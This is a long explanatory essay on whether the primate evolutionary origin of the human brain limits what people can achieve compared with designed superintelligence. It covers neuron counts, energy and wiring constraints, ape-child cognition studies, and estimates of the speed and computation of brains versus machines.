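# Does the ape ancestry of the human mind limit what people can accomplish, compared with designed superintelligence?

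## What the claim says and who disputes it

Human intelligence evolved by natural selection in primates that foraged for food. People now use it to prove theorems, design aircraft and run governments, none of which those ancestors did. Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that this ancestry is a built-in handicap that a designed machine need not share. Others answer that the human mind is general enough to learn anything learnable, or that tools and institutions, rather than brains, limit what people achieve.

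The best-known version of the handicap claim comes from *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He makes it in two passages, which differ in what they claim.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that humans are far from the smartest species biology could produce. They are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and they fill that niche because they reached it first, not because they suit it especially well. The line is the first entry on Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes* page. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, summarized the claim as humans being the dumbest animals able to build a global community.

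The argument depends on the remark about getting there first, and seems to run like this. Suppose that founding a civilisation takes some minimum of intelligence, and that intelligence in the human lineage rose slowly over many generations. The first species to reach the minimum would begin on farms, cities and machines fairly soon afterwards in evolutionary terms, before it had time to grow much cleverer. So the founders should be near the bottom of the range of minds capable of founding a civilisation. This gives some reason to think that cleverer animals are possible, but it doesn't show how much cleverer they could be, or what a species near the minimum can do once it has writing, laboratories and computers. Bostrom's "probably" also matters, since Earth offers only one such species to look at.

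The other passage, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints in full, is about machines. It starts with eyesight. Seeing feels effortless and a geometry exercise feels hard, yet turning the flat patterns on two retinas into a three-dimensional world of recognisable objects takes a massive amount of computation. Bostrom explains that the brain has dedicated machinery for vision, which works below awareness and takes up no attention. He suspects that music, language and social life have similar support. Engineering, computer programming and business strategy lack it, so people must rely on "clunky general-purpose cognition" for them. He thinks an artificial mind with built-in support for these fields would have big advantages.

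Someone could accept either passage and reject the other. In the "stupidest species" line, Bostrom compares humans with other animals that might have evolved, while in the "clunky cognition" line he compares them with machines. Humans could be the cleverest animals that biology allows and still have no inborn knack for programming. Such built-in support is also only the last of ten advantages that Bostrom lists for digital minds. Several of the others, such as faster components and easy copying, have little to do with apes in particular. Part of the alleged handicap would therefore apply to any intelligent animal with neurons, whether or not it descended from primates.

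### Three readings of "what people can accomplish"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "people", which may mean one person alone, a society with all its equipment, or every human who will ever live.

On the narrowest reading, the claim is about one person working without paper, a computer or colleagues, and many examples support it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI whose work influenced Bostrom's, points out in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that people need their full concentration, with trillions of synapses firing, to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is far weaker than programs that are no longer particularly hard to write.

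The multiplication problem is very different for someone with a pencil, so the claim can also be read more broadly, as one about a limit on people together with their tools, records and institutions. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short piece that shares its title with the later book, contains this version of the claim. Bostrom writes that all inventions, philosophical ideas and scientific theories have had to pass through some human intellect, so human brain power is arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. Such a limit might only slow people down, since a civilisation of slow thinkers might reach every result that a civilisation of fast ones would, but centuries later. The delay would limit what people can accomplish if something happened in the meantime to make the result useless or stop the work.

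On the most ambitious reading, the claim is that ape ancestry limits what people can understand. Yudkowsky remarks that a chimpanzee couldn't tell Einstein from the village idiot. If some possible mind is as far beyond humans as humans are beyond chimpanzees, there may be subjects that no person could ever grasp, however much time, paper and teaching they had. Philosophers call this cognitive closure, meaning that a mind cannot form the concepts a subject requires.

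Evidence for one of these readings doesn't necessarily support another, and can even count against it. Carlsen's losses to computers show a limit on one unaided player, but people wrote the programs that beat him, so the same games also show what people can do with tools. Someone who can't multiply three-digit numbers mentally may still understand multiplication perfectly well. People can also succeed at something without understanding it, as brewers did for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. No one could design and build an airliner alone, so airliners are good evidence of what organised groups can do, but they don't show that humans can comprehend every subject.

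### Some terms

A structural limit comes from how a mind is built, so effort, teaching or practice cannot remove it. The speed at which nerve cells fire is a structural limit, but ignorance of calculus is not, because a course can cure it. Critics of the human mind often list its failings without saying which are structural, and failings that a good teacher can fix are weak evidence that ape ancestry limits what people can accomplish.

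A generalist is an organism or system that can handle many kinds of task. A specialist system is a machine designed or trained for one kind of task. Goldfeder and colleagues' favourite example of a specialist is AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins.

Superintelligence is an intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program doesn't qualify because it covers only one domain. Bostrom's own definition, which *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* quotes, uses "the cognitive performance of humans" as the comparison but doesn't specify which humans. A machine that outdid every individual physicist would be superhuman at physics by that comparison, but it might still fall short of the profession as a whole, with its journals, instruments and tens of thousands of members.

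Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the example of a digital mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person. It would do a year's worth of human thinking in about 53 minutes.

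*Collective superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Leo and Pablo, follows Bostrom's book in defining a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system. Today's companies, governments and academic fields illustrate the principle but don't qualify, because they are existing systems. An academic field with vastly more researchers and far better organisation would qualify. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 guide for an online reading group on the book, explains how such a system differs from a fast one. Someone who worked at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. A group can also respond more slowly than its members. When a shopper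 steals chewing gum from the retailer Target, an employee can react as fast as anyone could, but any cleverness the company adds comes from procedures and incentives it designed months or years earlier.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter. The usual example is the difference between humans and other animals. A chimpanzee whose brain ran a thousand times faster would presumably still be unable to do algebra.

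Each form of superintelligence suits some tasks better than others, and Bostrom calls what a system can do by itself its direct reach. But he also thinks that any of the three forms could in time create the other two, so their indirect reach would be the same. If something similar holds for ordinary human groups, then what people can eventually accomplish includes whatever their machines can do. In that case, the limit on people with tools depends partly on who gets credit for a result that a machine found and no person could have found.

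### The main positions

Bostrom and Yudkowsky defend the claim that ape ancestry handicaps the human mind, and they expect designed minds to go far beyond human ones. Yudkowsky says humans are adapted to hunt deer on the savanna and then argue for a larger share of the meat, and he compares Einstein's doing physics with such a brain to building the fastest car ever made entirely out of Jello. He also places Einstein and the village idiot almost side by side on a scale that extends far past both, and Brundage notes that Bostrom adopted this picture. *Plenty of Room Above Us* (2011), a later essay, likewise argues that human ability is not a natural plateau but an accidental marker that depends on such things as slow neurons and the width of a primate's birth canal.

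Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for years, agrees that humans have severe limits but explains them in nearly the opposite way. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called human intelligence "actually quite specialized". In their paper, Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues argue that people feel general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

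Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disagrees. He wrote in a December 2025 reply to LeCun that brains are "in fact extremely general" and could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the reply.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that biology does not constrain human ability, because people's power over their surroundings comes from knowledge and technology. They see AI as one more tool that adds to this power, and they consider the usual concept of "superintelligence" incoherent.

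The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio raised a different doubt in 2015, in remarks that Brundage quotes. He suggested that AI research might one day hit a wall of "exponentially growing complexities", and that human intelligence might face the same wall. He thought this could explain why whales and elephants, whose brains are bigger than ours, are not superintelligent. He offered this as an informed guess. If he is right, the limit comes from the difficulty of the problems rather than from our ape ancestry, and a designed mind would face it too.

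### Too general, or too specialised?

Bostrom and LeCun criticise the human mind for opposite reasons, and they can't both be right unless they mean different things by "general". Bostrom thinks the mind is too general because it has nothing better than all-purpose reasoning for engineering or programming. According to LeCun, it is too specialised, doing well at what mattered to our ancestors and badly at nearly everything else.

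Bostrom and LeCun probably mean different things. Bostrom describes a method, the slow, conscious, all-purpose thinking that people apply to any subject for which evolution gave them no special equipment. LeCun describes results, the range of tasks that people do well by a nonhuman standard. Both complaints could be fair, since a mind could have an all-purpose method and still get poor results with it on almost every task. The two accounts agree that people have no inborn machinery for chess and play it badly.

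The remaining disagreement is about what a better mind would look like. Bostrom imagines one artificial mind with human abilities plus extra modules, which make it better at engineering without making it worse at anything else. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that when resources are limited, a system that has to do everything will lose to one that specializes, so they would use separate machines to fold proteins and to fold laundry. They think a single mind that beats the specialists in every field is a strange goal, unless it is really a collection of specialists.

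John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, had taken a position between these two. Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, describes the human mind as a bundle of "idiot savants", evolved programs that are each brilliant in one domain, such as spatial relations, emotional expressions or contagion, and useless outside it. His iron law is that any program that makes a mind intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others. He concludes that there can be no master algorithm for general intelligence and that adding neurons or transistors won't produce one, a view close to LeCun's. But Tooby also thinks that intelligence grows as different programs join the bundle, provided that something in the mind can tell which program to trust with which problem, and that evolution has tried only a tiny subset of the possible programs. This would leave plenty of room for minds better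 than ours, as Bostrom expects, though in Tooby's account even the best would have blind spots, which new programs can shrink but never eliminate.

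## How evolution shaped the human brain and what held it back

### An ordinary primate brain, only larger

The human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms, roughly three times as much as a chimpanzee's. Elephant brains are two to three times heavier than ours, and some whale brains are four to six times heavier, so weight alone can't explain human abilities. The usual explanation used to be that humans have an exceptionally large brain for their body size. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a Brazilian neuroscientist, thinks this explanation is inadequate because two brains of the same weight can contain very different numbers of neurons, the nerve cells that process information.

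Herculano-Houzel and a colleague devised a way to count neurons by breaking brain tissue down into a liquid in which the cell nuclei float freely, then counting the nuclei. Her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) compares the results for more than 30 species of mammal. Among rodents, a species with ten times as many neurons as another needs a brain about 35 times as heavy, while among primates the brain is only ten or eleven times as heavy. A rodent brain of human size would have about 12 billion neurons. The average human brain has 86 billion by her count, which is what the primate pattern predicts for its size. In the title of *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she called it "a linearly scaled-up primate brain".

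The often-cited figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, reanalysed the studies behind it and concluded that the true number could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. Even 61 billion is more than twice the 28 billion that Herculano-Houzel predicts for a chimpanzee.

She also predicted, wrongly, that humans have more neurons than any other animal. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion in an African elephant. But 251 billion were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, leaving about 6 billion in the rest of the brain. The human cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that reasoning and language depend on, has about 16 billion neurons according to the 2024 review *The uniqueness of the human brain*, although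 the studies it cites give averages from 10 to 21 billion. If neuron numbers explain human ability, the neurons in the cortex probably matter most.

Herculano-Houzel and Jon Kaas, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, used the volume of fossil skulls to estimate how many neurons our extinct relatives had. They estimated 27 to 35 billion for the australopiths, early relatives that walked upright, about 62 billion for *Homo erectus*, and 76 to 90 billion for Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*, which is within the range of living people. This growth may not have needed many new genetic changes. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, a paper on the evolution of intelligence, attributes it mainly to a change in timing, in which a few regulatory genes work differently and a human baby's brain keeps growing at the foetal rate into early infancy.

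### Food, birth and a long childhood

Herculano-Houzel found from measurements that rodent and primate brains use about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons. A human brain, with 86 billion neurons, therefore uses about 516 kilocalories a day, a quarter of what the whole body uses. An ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain would have had 60 billion fewer neurons and needed 360 fewer kilocalories a day. The difference is only about four slices of bread, but great apes already spend so much of the day finding and chewing raw food that they probably couldn't eat that much more. A large body also needs more calories, and Herculano-Houzel suspects that no primate could feed both a human-sized brain and a body like a great ape's. No known fossil combines the two. She favours the hypothesis that cooking removed this limit, since cooked food yields more energy and takes less time to eat.

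Birth also limited brain size. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, explain that walking upright restricted the width of the birth canal, which in turn limited the size of a newborn's head. A newborn's brain also uses about 60 per cent of its energy, which the mother must supply. More growth after birth would ease both problems, but a longer helpless childhood was far more dangerous among foragers than it is today. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a figure of only 0.0004 per generation for selection on human brain weight during the Pleistocene, and conclude that trade-offs held brain size back even when it was rising fast.

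### Why a better brain of the same kind is hard to grow

Even with plenty of food and safe Caesareans, a species would still face physical limits on its brain. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes the main difficulties, most of which come from wiring. Neurons send signals to each other along thin fibres called axons. A bigger brain needs longer axons, so signals take more time to arrive. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and increases signal speed by only about 40 per cent. Thicker axons also take up more room, which pushes the parts of the brain further apart and makes the wiring even longer.

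*Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, an electron-microscope study of three human brains and a macaque's, notes that most axons are no thicker in large species than in small ones, and that large brains only add a few thick fibres. Signals between distant regions therefore take longer in larger brains. Wiring also takes up a larger share of the brain as brain size increases. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* gives estimates of 11 per cent for mice, 27 per cent for macaques and 40 to 41 per cent for chimpanzees and humans.

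Brains can also economize by having fewer long connections. Herculano-Houzel found that in primates, the number of cortical neurons that send an axon into the white matter, where the long-distance fibres run, grows only as the 0.84 power of the total number of cortical neurons. A cortex with twice as many neurons would have about 1.8 times as many with these long-distance axons. This saving may have a drawback, since a 2009 brain-scanning study led by Martijn van den Heuvel found that people with more direct routes between brain areas tended to have higher IQs.

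Smaller neurons, packed closer together, would shorten the wiring, but they would also be noisier. An axon carries its signal using ion channels, tiny protein valves that let charged atoms through. As Castelvecchi explains in *Faster, Smaller, Better*, the valves open and close at random many times a second, and voltage only changes how likely they are to do so. One accidental opening has no effect in an axon of normal width, but in a very thin one it can start a false signal that travels the length of the axon.

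Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to work at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred. *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* found that axons wider than 500 nanometres conduct reliably. Those in the grey matter of the cortex are only about 200 to 300 nanometres wide, according to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, so they could not be much thinner and still work.

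Laughlin doubts that any of this sets a hard limit, and expects diminishing returns as more resources go into the brain. These limits are still structural, and an octopus has the same problem with thin axons. Humans were lucky to have primate ancestors because, as Kaas found, primate cortical neurons barely grow as the brain gets bigger, so they stay densely packed. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing tens of kilograms.

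### The timing argument

Bostrom's remark that humans were merely the first species clever enough for civilisation rests on a claim about timing. According to Technically Exists' blog post *How intelligent are we?* (2018), evolution took about 50 million years and major structural changes to get from the brains of rat-like mammals to those of chimpanzees, then only about 5 million years and minor changes to get to human brains. Such a gradual process was unlikely to stop just as civilisation began, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, too recently for evolution to have made more than slight changes since. People should therefore still be close to the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation.

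Human brains have probably changed little in the 12,000 years, or about 480 generations, since the first farms. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation that improves its carriers' reproductive success by 0.1 per cent takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it. With a 10 per cent advantage it takes only 92, so strong selection can change people in historical times. For example, the ability to digest milk as an adult spread within the past 5,000 to 10,000 years. But Bostrom and Sandberg also report that selection on most traits in nature is weak, and intelligence probably depends on very many genes, so a large rise in intelligence since the first farms is unlikely.

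The weaker part is the assumption that intelligence was still rising when farming began. Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* says that people looked like us from 200,000 years ago but began to act like us only about 50,000 years ago. Archaeologists have since found earlier signs of modern behaviour. Either way, people with roughly modern skulls lived for well over 100,000 years without farming. Neanderthals had about as many neurons as we do and never farmed. If the brain was good enough for farming during most of that time, farming also depended on something that came later, perhaps accumulated knowledge, denser populations or a steadier climate.

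Brain growth may also have levelled off because the added burdens in food, birth and childhood had come to equal the benefits. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* goes further and argues that selection for higher intelligence limits itself. On that view, our ancestors could have been well above the minimum intelligence needed to found a city for a very long time before anyone did. This would undermine the timing argument, but it would not show that humans are near the highest possible intelligence, because a plateau that depended on how hard it was to get food in the Pleistocene reflects the conditions of that period.

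Even if the timing argument is sound, it doesn't show how much intelligence is possible. If civilisation takes 100 units of intelligence, the maximum could be 110 or 10,000, and the first farms would have appeared at the same date. Technically Exists says it seems unlikely that the minimum for civilisation is also the most that physics allows. That is a sensible guess, but it rests on general plausibility rather than on the timing. Trade-offs in wiring and noise suggest that the maximum for a brain made of neurons might not be very much higher than our own intelligence, but they don't constrain machines without neurons, which face other physical limits.

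### Where evolution left room for improvement

Bostrom and Sandberg offer a more careful way to decide whether people could improve on an evolved trait. For any proposed enhancement of healthy people, such as a drug or genetic change, they ask, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If there is no good answer, the change probably has a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of good answer, and each applies to some part of human thinking.

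The trade-offs that shaped the human brain have changed. A brain that burned more fuel would have endangered a forager in a lean season, but it would be no trouble to someone with a reliable supply of food. The demands on the brain have changed too. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that life on the savannah rewarded people who noticed movement at the edge of their vision, while the ability to shut out everything except an abstract problem had few uses. Hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten. Writing is about 5,500 years old, too recent for evolution to have adapted the brain to it. So there are good evolutionary reasons why people find long concentration and mathematics hard, but none of them implies that a mind better at these things would be worse off today.

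Another answer is that people value things that natural selection does not favour. Someone may want to be better at mathematics because it is beautiful or pays well, even if it never helped anyone leave more descendants. But Bostrom and Sandberg argue that anyone who uses this answer to justify an enhancement should be able to say how the extra ability would have reduced reproduction, and should be willing to accept that effect. Otherwise the unknown drawback might be a serious illness.

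The remaining answer is that evolution could not produce the trait. Living cells cannot make some materials, and Bostrom and Sandberg mention that animals could hardly have evolved fast silicon chips to assist their neurons, however useful these would have been. Evolution also gets stuck where every small change makes an organism less fit, even though a big one would help. A gene can also have both good and bad effects. One variant of the apolipoprotein E gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, but it makes childhood diarrhoea less common and may protect mental development early in life. Finally, a useful trait may not have had time to spread.

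The method can show that evolution gives no reason to expect an improvement to fail, but someone still has to make the improvement work. Stimulants such as modafinil, which keep people awake, don't easily pass this test, because sleep has functions besides saving energy that nobody fully understands. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) restates the method with the same caution.

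The limits on what evolution can build matter most for the comparison with designed minds. Cheap food and safer births might allow a somewhat larger or busier brain, but it would still face the problems of long wires and noisy channels, whereas an engineer doesn't have to use neurons at all. Heinrich Reichert, a neurobiologist at Basel, compares evolution to someone who has to build a battleship out of modified aeroplane parts.

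### From ape to human

Another argument for large gains beyond the human level compares humans with chimpanzees. Humans have about three times as many neurons, on much the same plan, and as a result they decide whether chimpanzees survive as a species. If such a modest change had such vast effects, another of the same size might leave us in the chimpanzees' position. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online essay, attributes a version of this argument to Yudkowsky and calls it pretty compelling, but criticizes it for relying on a single case. The essay suggests looking at other pairs of species, such as chimpanzees and leopards. Chimpanzees are surely cleverer than leopards, but they have no control over the leopards' future.

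If people are better than apes at everything because they have more of some general ability, then still more of it might have equally dramatic results. The case for extrapolating is weaker if people instead have a particular talent that apes lack. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tried to find out which is closer to the truth. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but were years away from school. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as space, quantities and causes. The others were about learning from people, communicating with them and working out what they want. A general advantage should show up in both kinds of task, and a special talent for culture only in the social ones.

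| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Tracking a reward after it changes place | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Finding a hidden reward from a noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution someone has shown | 86% | 10% | 7% |
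| Seeing what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children scored twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong support for the idea that humans evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, which children use to learn everything else. They acknowledged that the human speciality might instead be understanding hidden causes in general, including the thoughts that cause people's behaviour, because the children also beat the apes at judging causes when no tool was involved.

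About half of the children's lead in the social score comes from a single task with three trials, in which the participants had to copy a demonstration. The overall score is the average of three groups of tasks, and this task is the only one in its group. Without it, the children would still have a clear lead, averaging about 69 per cent to the chimpanzees' average of about 49 per cent.

The comparison may also be unfair. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* argues that the apes and children in such studies differ in much besides species, since the apes are caged, have had different preparation and are of different ages. In this experiment, the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, some worked through a mesh panel, and they had to learn from a human rather than a member of their own species. Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated such objections. They reported that the apes were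 bolder than the children with unfamiliar people and objects, and that earlier studies had found no significant effect from using human partners.

The tie on the physical tasks may mean less than it seems. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as the apes on the same tests, though their brains are much smaller than those of chimpanzees. Either brain size matters little for such problems, or the tests are too easy to show the benefits of a bigger brain. The children's brains were also far from mature, and an adult engineer clearly understands causes better than a chimpanzee does. David Premack, a psychologist who studied ape intelligence for decades, made a different criticism in Scientific American's *Human Toddlers Trump Apes on Social Skills*. He said that an animal's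 ability is always narrow and tied to one goal, whereas people can apply theirs to many goals. If so, a test that scores abilities one at a time could miss the main difference.

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, builds on the cultural explanation to reject the analogy with future machines. He thinks the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from two steps from nothing to something. Humans acquired symbolic language, which lets them store and develop knowledge, and they began to improve on their ancestors' technology. A cleverer mind could have better physics than an educated person, but it couldn't repeat the step from having no physics, as chimpanzees do, to having some. Vinding also points out that most of the gap opened long after the human brain had reached its present form, as culture built up over thousands of years. The analogy is therefore misleading, because human power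 came largely from what people learned from one another rather than from the brain itself.

The difference between chimpanzees and modern human society is a poor measure of the value of extra neurons. It would be fairer to compare chimpanzees with humans of 100,000 years ago, who had brains like ours but lived in small bands and used stone tools. The biological change was still necessary, since no chimpanzee has learned physics by growing up around humans.

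Vinding's argument is less convincing as a forecast. Language can't be invented twice, but there may be other steps of comparable importance, and a creature without language would have struggled to guess what it was missing. One candidate is the ability to copy a finished skill from one digital mind to another, whereas people have to teach every child from the beginning. Humans can't do this at all, so it would also be a step from nothing to something, though it would come from being digital and wouldn't require a cleverer mind.

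## Speed, size and energy in brains and machines

A machine could be much faster than a person without being any cleverer. Bostrom lists speed first among the advantages of digital minds. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, he says that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Axons carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while processors can communicate by light, at 300 million metres a second.

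### How big a fast brain can be

Bostrom uses these speeds to work out how large a brain can be if all its parts are to work closely together. If a signal must cross the brain and return within 10 milliseconds, at 120 metres a second it can travel 0.6 metres each way. A sphere 0.6 metres across has a volume of about 0.11 cubic metres. For signals at the speed of light, the same calculation gives a machine 1,500 kilometres across. Bostrom's own figure is a volume of 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, which fits a smaller machine whose signals travel at about 70 per cent of the speed of light, roughly as they do in glass fibre. He compares this to the size of a dwarf planet.

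A human brain takes up well under two litres, far less than Bostrom's limit of about 113 litres. But that limit assumes signals travel at 120 metres a second, which only the thickest axons reach. The thinnest conduct at around one metre a second, and at that speed two neurons can exchange signals within 10 milliseconds only if they are less than 5 millimetres apart. Most of the quick exchanges in a brain must therefore be local.

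Larger brains don't run more slowly than smaller ones, as Jiang (2026) notes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*. Mammals' brains differ in volume by several thousand times, yet their electrical rhythms have much the same timing. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that muscles set the pace. Muscle proteins are similar in all mammals, so commands have to arrive on a similar schedule whatever the size of the brain. A computer working on a proof doesn't have to control muscles, so this constraint wouldn't apply to it.

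### A hundred steps in a second

A neuron that fires 200 times a second needs 5 milliseconds for each spike, the brief electrical pulse it sends down its axon. The signal then has to reach the next neuron and help trigger a spike there, so 10 milliseconds is a more realistic time for one step in a chain. A thought that takes under a second therefore has room for about a hundred sequential steps, and Bostrom thinks the real number may be only a few dozen.

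People can recognise a face in a fraction of a second because millions of neurons work on different parts of the image at once. This doesn't help when each step needs the result of the one before. If someone has to square a number, square the result, and so on a thousand times, extra neurons can speed up each multiplication, but the last one can't start until the others are finished. Bostrom points out that many of the most useful algorithms in computer science are hard to divide into parts that can run at the same time. He thinks a brain would do many tasks far more efficiently if it had a fast sequential processor as well as its talent for recognising patterns.

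By itself, the limit of a hundred steps per second only makes long calculations slow. In an hour, a person can take about 360,000 steps if they can keep track of the intermediate results, which is hard because working memory holds only a few items.

Bostrom's ratio of ten million also exaggerates the difference between brains and machines, since a neuron does more with one spike than a processor core does in one cycle. Most neurons have thousands of synapses, the junctions where signals arrive from other neurons, and combine these signals before firing. A fair comparison has to allow for the number of machine steps needed to do the same work.

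### The argument for thinking 10,000 times faster

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that transistors, the tiny switches in a chip, can flip billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. To allow for a spike doing more work than a flip, they suppose that a machine needs 1,000 flips, one after another, to match one spike. At a billion flips a second, the machine would do the work of a million consecutive spikes each second, making it 10,000 times faster than neurons.

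Transistor flips add time only when they happen one after another, not side by side. A machine could therefore use a vast number of transistors for each neuron and still be this fast, as long as no chain of dependent flips was longer than 1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares consider 1,000 very generous. Needing that many would be like having to read the strength of each spike a thousand times in a row, with each reading changing the next.

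They also acknowledge that their figure covers the information a spike carries but omits the computation that decides whether the neuron fires. They know of no consensus on how much computation this takes, but they would be surprised if it needed a chain of well over a thousand flips. If it adds another 1,000 flips, the machine is 5,000 times faster than a brain. If the whole chain is 100,000 flips long, the machine is still 100 times faster, and the advantage disappears only at about ten million flips. The omission could therefore change the figure a great deal without changing the conclusion that transistors allow much faster thought.

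A more serious gap is the one between a transistor and a working machine. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine circuits wired to compute which neurons will fire next, but they admit that the simplest version, with fixed wiring and neurons that are either on or off, could not learn and probably could not do what a brain does. Real computers also spend much of their time moving data. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) conclude in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that memory and the connections between chips have replaced processing power as the main hardware bottlenecks in simulating mammalian brains.

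They consider missing data a more fundamental obstacle, because researchers rarely have both a wiring map and recordings of activity from the same brain. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a simulator for 100 trillion synapses, about as many as the lower estimates for a human brain, but a simulation of that size can still have the wrong connections. The figure of 10,000 is best read as a claim about what current transistors could do if someone knew what to compute. Yudkowsky and Soares offer it as a bound on what physics allows and do not predict how fast any particular machine will think.

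### How much computing a brain does

The length of the longest chain determines how fast a machine could think, but the total computation determines how much hardware it needs. Researchers usually measure computation in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to do anything the brain can do, given the right software.

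Carlsmith's main method counts signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he estimates that a typical neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second, far below its peak rate. So 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to work out each spike's effect, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He also estimates the computation that Yudkowsky and Soares leave out. Modelling whether a neuron fires might take 100 to a million operations a second, which for 10¹¹ neurons again comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This modelling could therefore need as much hardware as everything else, though much of it might run in parallel and add little time.

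Other methods give a wider range. Carlsmith also scaled up to the whole brain from estimates for the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. An old estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, scales up to 10¹² to 10¹⁵. Neural networks that predict the retina's real output need far more computation, and scaling up from them gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith gives less than a 10 per cent chance that matching the brain needs more than 10²¹.

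Recent estimates still differ by large factors. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, uses 10¹⁶, with a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives about 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10¹⁸, largely because it uses neurons' maximum possible firing rate, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, whereas Carlsmith uses the average. Much of the spread comes from choices like this about what to count, so better measurements of neurons would only partly narrow it.

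Carlsmith compares his task to asking how many bricks would do the same job as an old steel bridge. The answer may be a number that is enough, but not necessarily the smallest that would work. A designed mind might need much less computing than a brain, particularly if evolution left the brain with wasteful methods. Chips have also become powerful enough to make the question less pressing. By Sharma's figures, one of Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chips peaks at about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second using very low-precision numbers, which is 50 times Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. Memory and data transfer would keep the chip well below that peak in practice.

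### What thinking costs in energy

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the brains of all 8.1 billion people alive use 162 gigawatts, or roughly 1,400 terawatt-hours a year. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). Human brains therefore used nearly three times as much energy as data centres. Much of what data centres do is not AI, and Sharma assumes that only 5 to 30 per cent of their computing in 2024 was of the kind that machine learning uses.

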